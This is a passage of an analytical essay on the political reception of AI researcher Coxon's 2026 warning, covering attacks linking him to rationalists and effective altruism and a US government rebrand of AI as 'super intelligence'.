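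The administration had opposed new AI rules before Coxon resigned, for economic and military reasons that did not depend on rationalists, so it would be a mistake to credit this outcome to the attacks. The attacks may have helped it hold that position by giving Republicans a reason to distrust the warning. But nobody has identified a member of Congress who asked for action after 8 September and withdrew the request after learning about EA or the rationalists.

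The government also adopted a term that rationalists had done much to popularise. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that by mid-November federal agencies were replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", although some experts found the new term more aspirational than accurate. The Pentagon renamed its main AI office to match. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that outside experts then complained that the office was telling the public less than it used to. Trump's officials used the term for something the United States should have first, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky had used it for a danger. That same autumn, the officials attacked the movement most worried about superintelligence.

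### Coxon as a test of the label

Coxon's case is weak evidence about whether the association with rationalists damaged him. The public heard his warning before it heard about his background, so a collapse in interest after the profile would have suggested that it did. But interest in any news story fades after a week or two, and by 17 September the subject had grown far beyond one man. PBS News interviewed him that evening and introduced him as a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. The producers had probably arranged the interview before the profile appeared, so it shows only that they didn't cancel it.

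The attacks also mixed several associations. Marshall wrote about three movements at once, officials named only EA, and Gyges concentrated on Yudkowsky's circle and its sex lives. A reader who came to distrust Coxon that month might have been reacting to Bankman-Fried's fraud, to polyamory, to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon or to the word "rationalist". Marshall's "a lot of pause" is the clearest sign that membership itself made the warning somewhat less credible, because he gave membership as a reason for doubt while admitting that he could not judge the technical case. But he attributed his doubt to the movements' ideas, so he would presumably have felt it whatever the movements were called.

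Coxon had little to lose because he had already resigned and was leaving the industry, so no employer could punish him for having lived at Newspeak House. Hubinger had much more at stake because he was still working at Anthropic when Scientific American covered the dispute. He had agreed with the warning under his own name and had never hidden his debt to LessWrong. However, Anthropic is unusually tolerant in this respect, since its chief executive had said much the same thing about Coxon. A researcher at the Pentagon with Hubinger's opinions would have been a harder test of whether an employer would tolerate them.
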